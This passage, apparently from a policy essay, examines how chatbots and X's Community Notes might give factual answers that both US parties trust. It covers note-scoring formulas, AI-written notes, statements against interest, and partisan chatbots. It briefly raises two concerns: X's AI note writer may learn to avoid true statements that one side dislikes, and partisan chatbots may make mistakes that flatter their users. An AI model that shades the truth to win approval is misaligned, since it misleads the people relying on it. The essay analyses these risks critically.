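Note A would fail even if three-quarters of its raters leaned left and all of those left-leaning raters liked it, because the formula attributes their support to their shared viewpoint. Note B would still have to wait for more ratings, because the software lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, roughly by multiplying helpfulness by *n* / (*n* + 9), where *n* is the number of ratings. Note B's score would be only 0.29 after 10 ratings and would reach 0.40 after 24.

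This caution makes the system slow. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta publishes 6%. In simulations he cites, a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could keep a helpful note from appearing. He proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. When he tested this rule on past data, notes that X had also published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

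Community Notes raters can block an accurate note because one side dislikes it, so the system finds corrections that both sides accept and leaves out some of the most disputed ones. The notes that do appear seem reliable, at least on one contentious subject. In a study cited by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

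### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which human volunteers still rate. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such system for three months. It searched the web, looked for sources from across the political spectrum, and wrote 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from people who could see which notes came from AI.

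| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 |

All three groups rated the AI notes more helpful than human ones, but the evidence for right-leaning raters is fragile. When Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between individual raters and notes, the AI notes' advantage shrank to about 1 point out of 100 among right-leaning raters, compared with about 10 in the other two groups. Their main model implies that raters well to the right liked AI notes slightly less than human ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time.

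Raters praised the AI notes for good sources more often and called them argumentative or biased less often. The most distinctive complaint about the AI notes was that they weren't needed, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

In this study, X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, even though the AI notes were rated higher. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. When AI and human notes on a post appeared within an hour of each other, X published them at about the same rate.

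R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* seems to contradict this. It reports that over seven months X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, and 15.8% and 5.7% of those on politics. But R Street, a free-market think tank, compared all AI notes with all human notes, including human notes on obscure posts that few people rated. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer because it uses AI and human notes on the same posts.

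R Street also found that notes disputing factual claims cited US statistical agencies more than 3,500 times, and that AI writers cited them at a higher rate than human writers did. It doesn't report how raters on each side responded to those citations. Since X publishes the ratings, researchers could compare how left- and right-leaning raters judge notes that cite the Bureau of Labor Statistics with how they judge notes that cite a newspaper. This comparison would be cheap and could cover presidents of both parties, but it wouldn't replace a randomised experiment, because notes with different sources also make different claims.

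A few AI contributors have quickly taken over much of the note writing. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own AI writer alone produced 52% of them, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company. They trained it partly on notes that raters had found helpful, and it deletes notes that seem unlikely to pass. That saves volunteers' time, but it could teach the AI to avoid true statements that one side dislikes.

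A chatbot has to reply in seconds, so it can't wait for a day of ratings. Its developer could have people on both sides rate draft answers to common questions in advance. For an unemployment question, the raters might agree on an answer that gives both the monthly and the yearly change. If they couldn't agree on an answer about vaccines, the developer would still have to follow the evidence.

### Statements against interest

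When a politician says something that hurts their own side, people have good reason to believe it. A Republican might praise a Republican president's record whether or not it was good, so listeners learn little from the praise. They learn more when a Republican criticizes that record, because a Republican has less reason to invent the criticism.

The earlier formula for trust shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a rumour claims that a Democratic law will harm patients, and a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the rumour is false. She expects a Democratic senator to deny it 95% of the time if it is false and 80% if it is true, so his denial would raise her estimate from 40% to only 44%. She expects a Republican senator to deny it 30% of the time if it is false and 2% if it is true, so his denial would raise her estimate from 40% to 91%.

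Adam Berinsky tested whether the party of the person correcting a rumour affects who rejects it. He used the rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide who deserved care, which a third of Americans believed in July 2010 and another 22% were unsure about. In two experiments that year, reported in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), people read versions of a news story that varied in whether they included a correction and which party the person making it belonged to. Corrections from Republicans could make both Republicans and Democrats more likely to reject the rumour. Berinsky (2017) later concluded that who corrects a rumour matters as much as how they do it.

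He also found that asking people to repeat the rumour to themselves made them more likely to believe it, even weeks later, and that a strong correction didn't fully prevent this. An AI answer should therefore begin with the fact and mention the rumour as little as possible.

Newer research supports using corrections from people who speak against their own interest, but suggests that another approach is stronger. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared such corrections of election fraud claims with "prebunking", which here meant warning people about false claims and explaining how officials keep elections secure. Both increased confidence in US elections, but the effect of prebunking lasted longer, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering Election Credibility in the US and Brazil*. Corrections from credible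 sources also raised confidence in Brazil, so the method can work outside American party politics.

A chatbot could cite the evidence along with a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, it might reply: "No. More than 40 studies have found no link. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor who backed Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary, has also said vaccines do not cause autism." The answer has to explain who Cassidy is, because his statement carries extra weight only if readers know he had a reason to stay quiet.

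An agency's past conduct can also earn trust. If a Republican thinks the Bureau of Labor Statistics favours Democrats, a chatbot could mention the bureau's August 2024 correction, which was bad news for the Democrats.

The method requires a speaker whose support for the answer would be surprising, and on many questions there isn't one. It can also mislead, because most parties have a few members who disagree with the party line, and some of them are wrong. A chatbot that searched for a dissenter to support every answer could make a weak claim sound convincing. It should choose its answer from the evidence before looking for such a speaker. Readers may also decide that a politician who disagrees with the party no longer belongs to it, and the statement would then be less likely to persuade them.

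### Showing how the figure was made

An answer can also give readers more to judge than an agency's name. Alongside the unemployment rate, for example, a chatbot could give the counts behind it, the survey method, any revisions, and an estimate from an organisation that the government doesn't control.

The independent estimate could matter most to people who distrust the agency. If the two sources make their errors independently, their effects multiply:

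posterior odds = prior odds × (*h*₁ / *f*₁) × (*h*₂ / *f*₂)

The distrustful reader from the earlier illustration starts with a 40% belief that unemployment fell, and the agency's report raises it to 47%. Suppose he thinks a private forecaster would report a fall 80% of the time if there had been one and 30% of the time if there hadn't. If the forecaster also reports a fall, his belief rises to 70%, which is higher than any improvement to the official citation could raise it.

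But fully independent estimates are hard to find. The payroll company ADP publishes a monthly estimate of private-sector jobs based on its clients' records, but it doesn't measure unemployment, and it periodically adjusts its estimates to match official counts. A chatbot should explain such links, because two figures that rely on the same data confirm each other less than they seem to.

No published study seems to have tested whether showing a statistic's method, its revisions or an independent estimate changes what Republicans and Democrats believe. The closest evidence comes from Carey and colleagues' election experiments. In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), co-author Brendan Nyhan says prebunking works because it gives people "novel facts about how elections are secured".

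Another experiment, with 2,030 Americans, supports him because it tested the facts separately from the warning. Tech Policy Press reports that adding a warning made no significant difference, while Pesquisa FAPESP reports that messages without any mention of conspiracies worked better. On either account, the facts alone were enough. But an explanation of seasonal adjustment may be less reassuring, because it is harder to picture than election security precautions such as checks on ballots.

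Details can also backfire. Trump cited large revisions as evidence that officials had rigged the jobs figures, so a chatbot that lists a revision without explaining it may increase suspicion. Few people open even a single link, so they may not read a long answer either. The chatbot could give the rate and one sentence on the method, then offer the rest to anyone who asks. Researchers could test whether explaining the method affects trust by giving everyone the same official figure and showing half of them how the agency produced it.

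### A separate chatbot for each party

The most radical option is to give each party's supporters a chatbot they see as their own, instead of looking for one answer that both parties will trust. Both chatbots would be designed to be accurate. A conservative who ignores a correction from ChatGPT might accept the same correction from a chatbot with a conservative name and style.

People seem to want chatbots that share their politics. Most participants in He and colleagues' experiment picked the chatbot closer to their own political views, and Republicans and Democrats on X already favour different chatbots for fact-checks.

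Giving each party its own chatbot might get more people correct answers, but it might also give Republicans and Democrats conflicting answers more often. Suppose half of the people in each party use a shared chatbot that answers 90% of questions correctly. If each party had its own chatbot, 65% would use it, but it would be right only 85% of the time because some of its mistakes would flatter its users. The share of people who get a correct answer would rise from 45% to 55%. But if the two chatbots made their mistakes on different questions, a Republican and a Democrat who asked the same question would get conflicting answers 30% of the time. With the shared chatbot, they would usually get the same answer, even when it was wrong.

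In this example, separate chatbots would inform more people if they raised use from 50% to at least 53%. The case for them depends on whether many people avoid today's chatbots for political reasons. There is little sign of that, since Republicans and Democrats use chatbots about equally. Asking a model for a neutral answer also reduces the slant people see, without splitting the audience.

Early enthusiasm for a partisan chatbot might not last either. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from spring 2025 and found that 76.8% of users had called on it only once. The sample left out many exchanges, so that figure overstates how many people gave up, but it is a reason not to count every first-time user as a regular one.

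If each party had its own chatbot, the loss of shared facts would be hard to reverse. A company whose customers all belonged to one party would lose money by telling them things they didn't want to hear, and those customers would rarely see answers from the other party's chatbot. No one appears to have tested whether separate chatbots leave both parties better informed over time.

A safer version would connect both chatbots to the same official databases and let them differ only in tone and the arguments they discuss. Each could show the other's answer on request, so users could check whether the figures matched. Even if they did, each chatbot could still present the comparison that suited its users, so the two developers would also have to agree on which comparison answers the question. A panel drawn from both parties could make that choice for them.
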